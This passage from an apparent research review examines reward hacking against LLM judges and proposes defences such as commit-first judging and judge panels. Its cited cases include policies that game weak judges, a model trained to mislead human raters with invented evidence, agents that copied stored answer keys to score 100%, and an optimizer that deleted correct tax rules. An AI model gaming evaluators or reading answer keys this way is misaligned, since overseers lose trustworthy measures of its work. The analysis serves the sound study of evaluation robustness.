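|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

Mahmoud and colleagues say that the weak-judge policy lost a quarter of its gain after step 200, but the loss calculated from their own scores is 19%. Some of that loss could be due to chance, since each setting had only one training run and the peak is the highest of ten measurements. But all five later scores were lower than the peak, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

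### What the weak judge let through

The policy had mostly learned to write answers that came close to meeting a criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three groups. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer covered only some of them, such as advising a patient to call a doctor but not to stop taking a drug. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer only implied. In 29%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the specific claim.

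The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. GPT-5.4 described each case and a smaller GPT model sorted the descriptions, so the categories depend partly on those models.

The panel is a reasonable gold measure, but its advantage over the strong judge is unproven. On about 3,200 expert-labeled criteria per field, the panel's members scored between 79 and 81 on macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that averages accuracy on passes and fails. The strong judge scored 80 and the weak one 75 to 76. So when the panel and the strong judge disagree, it's unclear which one an expert would side with. The labeled answers also came from GPT-4 models, so we don't know how well the panel grades answers from a policy trained to score well with a judge.

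The strong judge did well in Mahmoud's runs, but in Liu's experiment a policy fooled the same model completely. The two studies used different prompts and rewards, and Mahmoud's runs ended by step 475, well before the step where Liu's gold scores jumped.

### When the rubric is the problem

Even a judge that applies a rubric perfectly can reward a bad answer if the rubric leaves something out. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rubric that checks only whether an answer names the capital of France. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia would get full marks.

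Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this failure in their medical run with the strong judge. The three panel models compared the trained policy's answers with the original model's on 500 questions, once with the rubric and once without it. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

The ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the two kinds of judging diverge.

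| | Original | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The rubrics may explain why. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 28% to 42%, while the share of error and unwanted-content criteria it satisfied fell from 52% to 50%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Longer answers contained more false claims, but mainly because they contained more claims. The share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to how many inclusion criteria an answer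 met.

This evidence is weaker than it looks from the headline numbers, because the prompt without a rubric wasn't neutral. Judges had to give a separate conciseness score, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. Those instructions are sensible for medical advice, but they penalize the trained policy's main weakness. A judge with different instructions might have split the questions more evenly.

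The problem also appears smaller on HealthBench, where about 22% of the rubric weight penalizes bad content. Judges without a rubric preferred the original in 57% of the pairs for which both kinds of judging had a majority winner (407 of 718), and the overall rating fell by only 0.24. The strong-judge policy scored better under HealthBench's rubrics, so whether it improved depends on the measure. No physicians compared the two.

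### What human readers found

A few studies have asked people to compare a judge-trained policy with its starting point, and they found real improvement.

The most thorough experiment is in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, by Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025). They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write research plans, using a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. The judge had a rubric for each research goal, which another model had extracted from a published paper. Twenty-five machine learning experts then compared plans for 100 goals. Three experts judged each goal, with 45 minutes for each comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, with a margin of error of about 5 points.

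Goel and colleagues add that when all three experts agreed, the trained model won 31 to 2. That margin is less decisive than it sounds, because three experts who voted independently and each preferred the trained model 70% of the time would be expected to produce about 34 unanimous wins and 3 unanimous losses over 100 goals.

The experts preferred the trained model's plans in 77% of comparisons on meeting the requirements and 73% on thoroughness, but in only 44% on clarity and 36% on feasibility. During training, the frozen judge rated the plans as increasingly cost-efficient, while Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger judge, rated them as less and less so.

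Goel and colleagues also chose carefully which version the experts saw, using the checkpoint from step 100. The frozen judge's overall score kept rising throughout training, but Claude's score began to diverge from it after about step 120, as later plans filled up with unnecessary detail. The 70% figure is good evidence for stopping early, but it doesn't show how experts would have rated plans from step 200.

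*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) had people compare short fiction from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model before and after training. People preferred the trained model 70.5% of the time. GPT-5.2 preferred it 73.9% of the time on FictionBench, a short-fiction benchmark, so the judged win rate roughly matched human preference.

In *MENLO* (2025), a study of how natural a model's answers sound to native speakers, an LLM judge greatly overestimated the improvement from training. The study trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with a judge that had learned from human ratings. Human raters in ten languages preferred the trained policy's answer in 56% of comparisons and the original's in 35%. A second judge, which had learned from the same kind of ratings but was not used to train the policy, preferred the trained policy's answer in 70% and the original's in 10%.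 Counting each tie as half a win, the trained policy's win rate was 60% according to the human raters and 80% according to the second judge.

The average scores, from 1 to 5, show how the error arose.

| | Original policy | Trained policy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 3.36 | 4.22 | +0.86 |
| Human raters | 3.31 | 3.67 | +0.36 |

The judge's average score was 0.05 points above the human average on the original policy's answers and 0.55 points above it after training. Checking the judge's average score before training would therefore have revealed almost no error. The larger error appeared even though the policy had never trained against this judge. The researchers suspect that judges reward a stylistic caricature of native speech.

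*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) reports a smaller human comparison of 30 pairs of research reports. Readers preferred its rubric-trained agent on all three dimensions, but they compared it with another research agent, DR Tulu-8B, so the result doesn't measure the gain from training.

### Human raters can be misled

People also make mistakes that training can exploit. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and to solve programming problems, two tasks with known answers. Then they asked people whether each model's answers were correct. The 35 readers had three minutes per question, and the 10 programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

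In this experiment, Wen and colleagues based the rewards for reading on reward models trained on human judgments, and the rewards for programming on the two simplest tests for each problem. Neither set of rewards came from a prompted LLM judge.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers people accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, model of general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
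| Reading, model of ratings for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The reading model got better at supporting wrong answers with invented or cherry-picked evidence. The programming model wrote tangled programs that were wrong but passed the evaluators' own tests. People spent about as much time on the new answers as on the old ones, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often.

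This weakens some human evaluations more than others. *MENLO*'s is less affected because its raters judged fluency and tone, and a native speaker's impression of these is close to what quality means. Goel's experts had much more time than Wen's readers, but they judged plans that nobody carried out, and a plan can look thorough without leading to a good result.

### Why real gains come first

In most of these experiments, quality improved for a while before the policies turned mainly to exploiting the judge, whereas the policies in Wang's math runs barely improved. One reason is that the open-ended policies could already do much of what the judge rewarded. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the medical rubric into the untrained model's prompt, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.75. Some of that increase came from facts stated in the rubric, but many of a rubric's points are for things like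 coverage, disclaimers and clear language, which a model can produce as soon as it learns that they matter. Wang's policies gained little even from training on the true answers, so they had few real improvements to find.

The formula for selection under normal error helps explain the order. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, and the share of a score advantage that reflects real quality is Var(Q)/(Var(Q) + Var(E)). If quality within a group initially has a standard deviation of 1 and the judge's error has a standard deviation of 0.5, 80% of a high-scoring answer's advantage is real. Training makes the policy's answers more alike in the qualities the judge can detect. If the standard deviation of quality falls to 0.25 and the error stays the same, only 20% of the advantage is real, and GRPO mostly reinforces the judge's errors.

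The exploitation rates fit this account. In the first 25 steps of the weak-judge medical run, 61% of the new credit was accepted by at least one panel member, and by the end that share had dropped to 35%. Rare exploits start with low exposure and take even longer to appear, which may be why the refusals in Liu's experiment took so many steps to emerge.

The order isn't guaranteed, though, because a judge that makes enough mistakes can reward mostly errors from the beginning. In Mahmoud's science run with the weak judge, the panel unanimously rejected 63% of the new credit from the first measurement.

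The same reasoning suggests that a new criterion could restart real progress, because answers would again differ in something the judge can assess. Motwani and colleagues tried this with short fiction, adding a criterion every 100 steps and giving the newest criterion half the total weight. With a fixed rubric, the win rate against the original model stalled between 55% and 65% within a few hundred steps. With staged criteria, it reached about 75% by step 1,300, averaged over five runs. The staged version also compared answers in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time, so the new criteria may not account for the whole difference.

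## Agent loops that select or rewrite by judge score

Selection and prompt rewriting need no training, so anyone with access to a hosted model can use them to optimize against an LLM judge.

### Revising one text

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration using college application essays. One model played both author and judge. The judge graded an essay from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail and style and suggested changes, the author rewrote the essay, and the cycle ran five times. The loop was run on 23 essays written by people, with GPT-3.5 and with GPT-4. Three hired readers graded every version without seeing the earlier ones.

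With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the readers' scores, which fell in the last round. Grammar was the only criterion on which both sets of scores kept rising. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were also too high, but the readers' scores rose in the later rounds, so the essays did improve.

Much of the inflation depended on the judge seeing the conversation. A second copy of GPT-3.5, which had the same rubric but saw only one essay at a time, gave scores close to the readers'. The gap between the judge's scores and the readers' was also clear only when author and judge could see the same number of earlier rounds. Shared blind spots between the two roles, which Pan and colleagues suggest arise because both are the same model, can't be the whole explanation, since the second copy was that model too. In this experiment, grading the final draft in a fresh conversation would have revealed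 most of the inflation.

Later work moved to changes that persist across conversations, such as the weight updates in Zhou's self-play and the prompt rewriting described below, so starting a new conversation was no longer enough protection.

### Selecting programs with an off-the-shelf judge

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested a judge that developers can download and use as it comes. It was the G-Eval metric from DeepEval, an open-source evaluation library, set up as the documentation recommends, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge model. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight solutions to a small Python task, the two with the highest scores seeded the next eight, and the search ran for 12 rounds, or 96 programs. The score was

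$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of visible tests passed}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{judge's score})$$

Tests hidden from the search measured whether each program was correct. Gozel called a program "diverged" if it scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. A program that passes every visible test needs only 0.6 from the judge to reach 0.8.

| Task | Diverged, run 1 | Diverged, run 2 | Hidden tests by the last round |
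|---|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals | 90 of 96 | 93 of 96 | Stuck at two thirds passed |
| Parsing durations | 37 of 96 | 41 of 96 | All passed |
| Two other tasks | 0 | 0 | All passed from the start |

The interval task is to write a function that joins intervals that overlap or touch, so (1, 2) and (2, 3) become (1, 3). The usual solution sorts the intervals and merges each one into the previous one if it starts no later than the previous one ends. The winning program allowed a gap of 1, so it merged (1, 2) and (3, 4) into (1, 4), although they don't touch. This rule would make some sense for whole numbers, since none lies between 2 and 3, and that may explain the mistake.

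The only visible test of touching intervals used (1, 2) and (2, 3), which the correct and faulty programs handle identically, so only the judge could have caught the fault. In its written verdict, the judge quoted the faulty condition, correctly described its effect on (1, 2) and (3, 4), said the task required this, and gave the program full marks.

The gap was there from the first round because Sonnet 5 made this error immediately and Opus 4.8 approved it. The average hidden-test results imply that only about four programs in the first run and two in the second were correct. Because the error was present from the start, the experiment shows little about how quickly a search finds a judge's rare mistakes. It does show that 12 rounds of selection can fail to remove a mistake that the writer and the judge both make.

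A smaller judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, did much better in the same setup. Only 4 of 96 programs diverged, compared with 90 under Opus, and the run ended with correct code. Gozel then asked each judge model to solve the interval task itself three times. Haiku succeeded every time, while Opus succeeded once and its solutions contained versions of the same mistake. Three attempts per model are too few to establish a difference in ability (if four of six attempts succeed, a given model gets all three of its attempts right by chance a fifth of the time). The comparison of the two as judges includes only one Haiku run, but the gap between 4 and 90 diverging programs is very large.

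A judge can apparently recognize a better solution than it writes. Neither model solved the duration task in three attempts, yet with Opus as the judge, both searches ended with correct programs. Gozel mainly uses whether a judge can solve the task itself as a predictor of when it will be reliable if it must commit to its own answer first.

Turning the judge's score into a strict pass or fail didn't help in the only run with this change. The evaluator's score reached 1.0, but the programs passed 83% of the hidden checks.

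The study is small, with four short tasks and models from one company. A rule Gozel set in advance for admitting tasks would have excluded all four. The interval task had only three hidden checks, and the task description didn't justify one of them. Dropping that check changes none of the diverged counts but lowers the average share of checks passed in the first run from 68% to 52%.

### Rewriting prompts in production

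Prompt optimizers apply the same pressure to a system's reusable instructions. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes months of running such optimizers at work. Nine of the ten test suites covered contracts and compliance documents, and the tenth covered code quality. In each round, one model diagnosed the failures, a second drafted an edit to the prompt, and a third reviewed the edit. A coordinating agent then applied the edit and reran the suite.

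Wahi counts eleven kinds of failure, although the catalogue has twelve entries.

| Where the fault lay | Failure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Leniency | Code with a serious memory leak got 4 out of 5 for robustness; an expert gave it 1 |
| Judge | Wrong priorities | An agent that flagged an illegal 36-month contract term failed for missing a stray semicolon |
| Judge | Rigid wording | A sound explanation failed because it lacked the expected phrase |
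| Judge | Score before reasons | Asking for reasons first raised exact agreement with reference scores from 23 to 28 of 54 repositories |
| Scoring code | Default rating | An emptied rubric improved the measured error |
| Scoring code | Format crash | Correct findings in an unexpected format crashed the scorer |
| Scoring code | Overlap rule | Correct but shortened quotations failed a 50% word-overlap test |
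| Labels | Inverted labels | The optimizer deleted correct tax rules to match wrong labels |
| Labels | Impossible case | A test required flagging an ordinary period as a violation |
| Optimizer or agent | Answer key | Agents read stored answers and scored 100% |
| Optimizer or agent | Judge's vocabulary | Approval of explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0% |
| Optimizer or agent | Small tuning set | A judge tuned to 80% agreement on 15 repositories reached 52% on all 54 |

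The vocabulary case is the clearest example of judge exploitation. A judge decided whether the agent's explanation of each problem meant the same thing as a human reviewer's. Certain terms swayed this judge, so the optimizer rewrote the prompt to put a standard preamble full of them before every explanation. The pass rate more than tripled, but the agent was no more precise at finding the problems.

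Wahi's claim that the whole gain came from wording goes further than the evidence. Precision at finding problems doesn't directly measure the quality of the explanations. According to the same catalogue, this kind of judge had also been failing sound explanations for lacking a phrase, so some of the new passes may have been deserved. The suites with this judge had at most 19 cases each. At that size, 23.1% must be 3 of 13, and 80.0% must be 4 of 5, 8 of 10 or 12 of 15, so the before and after scores cover different numbers of cases unless the figures pool several suites. The direction of the change is believable, but its size is uncertain.

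Prompt rewriting may also have produced real improvement. On the largest suite, of 100 cases, one run raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 cases available to the optimizer and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers this the only result that supports a claim of generalization. But 10.5 points is two cases out of 19, and rerunning an unchanged suite could change the result by one case. In addition, an LLM judge graded both sets, so the held-out cases could reveal memorization but not a trick that raises the judge's scores on all cases.

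### Faults outside the judge

Several of the most dramatic failures would have happened with a perfect judge, so they aren't evidence about how easily judges are fooled.

One loop was meant to improve a judge that rated code repositories from 1 to 5. The optimizer rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference scores, and in one edit it replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text with no ratings, and the scoring code silently filled in a 3 for each missing rating. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop promoted the broken prompt, and a person noticed only later.

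Giving every repository the same score can produce a lower average error than using a judge that rates each one but scores too high. If the reference scores for three repositories are 2, 3 and 4 and the judge gives 4, 4 and 5, its average error is 1.33, while rating everything 3 has an average error of 0.67. The optimizer had exploited the scoring code, and rejecting any output without ratings would have prevented this.

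Agents with file access got perfect scores by finding stored results from earlier tests and copying the expected answers. They scored 100% on a contract suite of 47 cases, while the same system scored 68.1% without file access and with the stored results deleted. On five other suites, scores were also 100% with the leaked answers, and ranged from 35.3% to 88.9% without them. The judge correctly found that the copied answers matched the key. The researchers noticed the copying because the agents had passed the impossible case from the table, which they could not have done by reading the contract honestly.

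The inverted labels did more lasting damage. A data-processing bug had marked some faulty contracts as compliant, including one that lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly flagged the omission, but the judge followed the label and marked the agent wrong. The optimizer then removed the tax rules from the prompt, which improved agreement with the labels but made the agent worse at its job.

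These cases need different fixes from the vocabulary case. A better judge might not reward stock phrases, but it can't correct a label it has been instructed to accept or stop an agent from opening a file.

### Gains that people confirmed

Search engines provide the best evidence that acting on a judge's scores can help people. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) used results from the 75 systems entered in a 2024 track of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. Each system had returned a ranked list of passages for each query, and the researchers re-sorted these lists by relevance grades from an LLM judge called UMBRELA. The systems consistently scored better against human relevance labels after the re-sorting. In the official evaluation, Clarke's team also used an LLM judge to rerank the organizers' baseline,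 which moved it from 9th to 4th place under human assessment.

The judge's own scores for the reranked lists were far too high. On NDCG, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards putting relevant results near the top, twelve systems scored above 0.95 when UMBRELA judged relevance but only 0.68 to 0.72 when people did. Such inflation is expected when the same judge both sorts and grades the lists.

Reranking also made the judge worse at comparing systems. Among the top 60, UMBRELA and the human assessors disagreed about which of two systems was better for 8% of pairs before reranking and 18% after. Among the top five, the rank correlation was −0.40, so they disagreed on seven of the ten pairs. The human ranking of the top five is also uncertain, because people labeled only 27 queries and the comparison has no error bars.

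Clarke's team designed one entry to exploit the automatic evaluation by pooling passages from 15 rankers and sorting them by LLM verdicts. The entry placed 5th under UMBRELA's judgments and 28th under human judgments. Clarke and Dietz don't report how the 15 rankers placed individually, so the entry could have improved on them even at 28th.

*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, a plain-language summary of this research, makes the broader claim that optimizing for a judge's approval tends to produce results people also prefer. The accompanying paper, Dietz's *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, cites three lines of work for this claim: the reranking experiment, a study by Farzi and Dietz that found similar gains with a judge that scores several criteria, and Crucible, a system that writes reports with citations. The human evidence is thinner for Crucible.

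Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Knowledge*, had Crucible discard any sentence that failed the evaluation judge's citation check. On one TREC task in 2025, the filter raised the automatic score for citation support from 0.83 to 0.99, and every filtered version scored at least 0.97. On a different task that year, human annotators scored the team's versions from 0.59 to 0.80. The two tasks aren't directly comparable, but people evidently saw differences between methods that the automatic score did not reflect. When the researchers compared a filtered and an unfiltered report on one topic, they couldn't agree which had more relevant facts, although one of them found the filtered report's citations more trustworthy.

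In another test, Dietz and colleagues gave Crucible the list of facts that the evaluation would look for. Together with the filters, this produced scores of 0.97 to 0.99 on every measure. They don't regard those scores as a real achievement, and the test is an example of a leaked answer key rather than judge error.

In *Scaling Search Relevance*, Christakopoulou, Velaga and colleagues at Apple (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter judge on human ratings of App Store search results, then had it label millions more. They added these labels to the training data for the store's ranking model. In a worldwide randomized test on ordinary users, the share of searches that led to a download rose by 0.24%, a small but statistically significant gain that was largest for rare searches. On separate human ratings, relevance improved by only 0.001 to 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the downloads are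 the stronger evidence. Downloads don't prove that users found the right app, but measuring them doesn't require an LLM judge.

Unlike the other systems in this section, the App Store ranker learned from the judge. But like UMBRELA's reranking, it could only reorder existing items, not write new passages or app descriptions to suit the judge. The judges' scores also added information that the original rankers lacked, which is probably why applying them once helped. A loop that writes new text each round has more chances to produce text that the judge overrates.

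### How the three methods differ

Selection, prompt rewriting and weight training all favor answers that the judge overrates, but they reach those answers in different ways.

| | Selection | Prompt rewriting | Weight training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Which draft the system returns | The instructions for later tasks | The probability of every answer |
| Which flaws it can reach | Those that appear among the drafts | Those that an instruction can bring out | Those that training can reinforce, including ones hard to put into words |
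| How a flaw spreads | One task at a time | To many tasks after one edit | Over many small updates |
| Early exploitation in experiments | Among the first 8 programs (Gozel) | After one edit (Wahi) | After about 800 graded answers (Wang's math runs) |

The last row isn't a fair comparison because the faulty interval program was already common before any selection, while the math policies had to learn their errors gradually. In the experiment with refusals, training needed more than 700,000 graded answers. Written feedback may also make prompt rewriting faster, for both real improvement and exploitation, because a critique can reveal in one sentence what the judge likes, while a training reward is a single number.

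Few studies directly compare reinforcement learning with methods that leave the model's weights unchanged. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, by Wahi, cites a 2026 study, *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, in which reinforcement learning was better at finding loopholes than such methods. The gap was 25-fold in an example about social-media engagement, but nothing suggests that this number applies elsewhere.

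Wahi also compares the methods exactly in an invented system with five possible answers. The system's average true quality starts at 0.31. In one version, the judge overrates two bad answers that together make up 4% of the output. Best-of-N raises quality to 0.68 at N = 8, but by N = 1,000 it nearly always picks the worse of the two, and quality falls to 0.10. A formula standing in for training peaks at 0.67 and drops to 0.40 under the strongest pressure tested. A formula standing in for a prompt with limited influence ends at 0.60, because it can't shift the output entirely to the rare answers.

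In the other version, the judge overrates a worthless answer that already makes up half the output. The limited prompt cuts quality to 0.04, and best-of-8 cuts it to almost zero. A limit on how far a method can move the system therefore protects against rare flaws but not common ones. These formulas don't model real prompts or real training, so the example doesn't show how the methods would rank in practice.

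A loop's distance from its starting point is also hard to limit. The KL formula for best-of-N covers one batch of drafts from a fixed model. In Gozel's search, the winners of each round shaped the next batch, so the formula doesn't bound the total change over 12 rounds. Prompt edits have no comparable formula, since a one-line addition can change far more answers than a long one.

Many systems combine selection, prompt editing and training, which can turn a rare flaw into a common one. Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 has a flaw that the judge always ranks first. Best-of-16 selection will return a flawed answer about 1.6% of the time. If a prompt edit raises the flaw's frequency to 1 in 20, best-of-16 will return one about 56% of the time. If a developer then trains a new model on the selected answers, the model will learn the flaw, and deleting the prompt edit will no longer remove it.

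## Designs that make a judge harder to exploit

Accuracy on fixed answers is a poor guide to whether a changed judge is harder to exploit, because a policy optimized against the judge soon stops writing answers like those. Huang's fine-tuned judge was more accurate than the original, but policies exploited it more often. A better test is to optimize a policy against the changed judge and check whether the gold measure rises with the judge's score. In such tests, larger judges and reasoning judges mostly delayed exploitation, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it. Researchers have tested most debiasing prompts only on fixed answers.

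### Rewriting the judge's instructions

Wahi spent six rounds trying to improve the judge that rated code repositories from 1 to 5. In each round, Wahi changed the prompt and compared the judge's ratings of 54 repositories with reference scores.

| Round | Change to the prompt | Exact matches | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions, to counter leniency | 24 | 0.69 |
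| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks in server code | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for leaks in interface code | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

Only round 6 stood out. In that round, Wahi left the rubric's wording alone and made the judge write its reasons before its score. A language model writes its output in order, so reasons that come after a score can only justify it.

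The new prompt gains only three repositories over the original prompt and five over round 5. Even if it corrected five ratings and broke none, a split that lopsided would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Engineers scored only 15 of the 54 repositories, and a model tuned to match them scored the rest. The table also measures agreement on a fixed set of repositories, which doesn't show whether the new judge is harder for an optimizer to exploit.

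### Committing to an answer first

Writing reasons first still leaves the candidate in front of the judge, where it can shape those reasons. Commit-first judging separates the two:

1. The judge reads the question and writes its own final answer in a form that a program can read.
2. The program records that answer, and nothing the judge does later can change it.
3. The system accepts the candidate only if its final answer matches the recorded one.

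The judge can see the candidate answer from the start, as long as it commits to its own answer before comparing the two. In Wang's problem about the children's pictures, the judge would have had to write down its own total first. If it wrote 41, the correct total, the candidate answer of 31 would fail, however convincing its working.

Zhou tested whether a judge is harder to fool when it must commit to its own answer before giving a verdict. The test used wrong answers from a policy that had already learned to fool the judge through self-play. A Qwen3-4B judge accepted 71.9% of them when the prompt told it to solve the problem itself and reject if uncertain. Requiring it to commit first reduced this to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the candidate answer in both cases.

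The sample had only 128 questions, so 1.2% is about one wrong answer. A larger test on 1,319 questions gave the same result. The judge solved each problem without seeing the candidate answer, which Zhou calls blind solving, and accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones.

Some of the improvement may come from the blind solver's larger token budget. In Zhou's runs with a Gemma policy, the blind solver could reason for up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge could write at most 256. The judge was also far better at the task than the policy, so its own solutions were in effect an answer key. It could solve 93% of the problems, while the Qwen policy, with its reasoning switched off, solved about 20%.

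### A ceiling set by the judge's own errors

A commit-first judge accepts a wrong answer only if it has committed to the same wrong answer. Therefore

$$\mathrm{FPR} \le 1 - (\text{judge's accuracy on the problems the policy got wrong})$$

An accuracy of 93% puts the ceiling at 7%. The measured rate is lower because when two solvers are both wrong, they often make different mistakes. The 71.9% from the other prompt is about ten times the ceiling, so if the judge was really solving the problems, the candidate must have been influencing its solutions.

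Optimization can raise the false-positive rate even under this design. Suppose a policy learned to copy the judge's answer to every problem. It would be wrong only on the 7% of problems that the judge gets wrong, and the judge would accept all of those answers, so the false-positive rate would be 100%. The formula allows this because the judge's accuracy on those problems is zero. But accepted wrong answers would make up only 7% of all answers. The judge's score can therefore exceed true accuracy by at most the judge's own error rate, which a developer can measure before training.

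Zhou also used blind solving as the training reward. Over three runs, the blind-solving judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. When the ordinary judge supplied the reward, its false-positive rate on the same questions rose from 65% to 89%. Blind solving prevented this inflation, but the policy's math accuracy barely changed under either reward.

### When the judge can't solve the task

A judge that commits to a bad answer can do worse than one that doesn't commit. In Zhou's test of selection among 16 programs, the judge first committed to an algorithm sketch. This narrowed the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the share of programs passing the tests from 38 to 23 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but widened it from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The exact-match ceiling doesn't strictly apply here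 because two correct programs rarely match word for word.

Gozel repeated the Python program search with a commit-first judge. Claude Opus 4.8 solved each task once before the search began, and that solution served as the standard for all 96 programs in a run.

| Task | Diverged, ordinary judge | Diverged, commit-first | Judge's recorded solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 | Correct |
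| Parsing durations | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 | Wrong |

On the duration task, the judge's own program accepted malformed input, and so did many of the winning candidates. One run mostly recovered, and its final programs passed 96% of the hidden checks. In the other run, the final programs passed two thirds of the hidden checks, the same share as the judge's own program, while the evaluator's score was 0.99.

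The success on the interval task was partly luck. Opus had solved that task in only one of three separate attempts, but the solution it recorded for the search happened to be correct. If that solution had been wrong, the search might well have settled on the judge's mistake, as it did in one of the duration runs.

Asking a judge to solve a few sample tasks, then grading its answers with hidden tests, is cheap. Gozel spent about 15 pence on this check for Opus. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, give a reason to run it on ordinary reference-free judges too. They model such a judge as a solver that accepts a candidate when it agrees with the judge's own solution. If the judge is right with probability c and spreads its mistakes evenly over the wrong options among k choices, then

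$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{ck-1}{2(k-1)}$$

A judge that guesses among k options answers a fraction c = 1/k of questions correctly and has an AUC of 0.5. Claude Sonnet solved 26.7% of research math questions with five options, which corresponds to a predicted AUC of 0.54. The measured AUC was 0.49.

A judge can fall far below the formula's upper limit. Zhou's Qwen judge solved 93% of its problems, and for open-ended numerical answers the limit on AUC is (1 + c)/2, or about 0.97. But after self-play, its ordinary verdicts had a J of 0.06, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.53.

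Chen and colleagues then let judges decide which edits to an agent's instructions to keep. On the math questions, the agent ended at 24% accuracy when a judge decided and 35% when a random rule did. On factual questions, a judge with a clearly useful AUC accepted no harmful edits, but it also rejected 44% of the helpful ones. The agent ended at 82.5%, below the 84.2% it reached with a judge that had failed the check and the 87.5% it reached with random decisions. Each setting had only two or three runs, so these rankings are uncertain. They suggest that the check can rule out a useless judge but can't identify one that will produce good results.

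Developers also need to consider how an accuracy figure treats unfinished answers. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Sonnet scored 84% on the questions it finished, but 63% when unfinished answers counted as wrong.

### Why most tools don't use it, and why essays can't

Gozel looked for commit-first judging in the default settings and documented examples of eight popular evaluation frameworks. Of the 27 configurations, three were for subjective tasks, and none of the other 24 used the method. Nine had the judge work through the problem step by step with the candidate already in view. All nine contain the same typo, which shows that they descend from one prompt.

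Thirteen of the 24 templates gave the judge a reference answer, which makes a committed answer less necessary, so the census somewhat overstates the neglect of committed answers. Developers also modify these templates before using them. Gozel, who discloses founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, tied every verdict to a specific software version so that others can check it.

Commit-first judging needs a final answer that a program can match. Two good essays on the same topic may have almost no sentences in common, and two sensible replies to someone considering a career change may recommend different things. An exact-match rule would reject nearly all good responses to such prompts. If the judge instead decides whether a candidate is "as good as" its own essay, the candidate can again influence the verdict.

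Zhou suggests, as future work, having the judge commit to a rubric before it reads the answer. That might have stopped the policy in Liu's experiment from inventing requirements and then meeting them. It wouldn't stop a judge from giving credit for a criterion that the answer only partly meets, the most common error in Mahmoud's experiment.

### Panels of judges

Replacing one judge with several seems like an obvious improvement, since an answer that fools one might not fool the others. How much a panel helps depends on how often its members make the same mistakes. If each of m judges has an error variance of σ² and their errors correlate at ρ, the variance of their average error is

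$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{m} + \frac{m-1}{m}\,\rho\right)$$

If nine judges made independent errors, averaging their votes would cut the error variance to a ninth of a single judge's. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on three sets of language-inference questions and found that they were worth only 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes. By the standard formula for averaging correlated errors, that implies an average correlation of about 0.4. Judges beyond the fifth added almost nothing.

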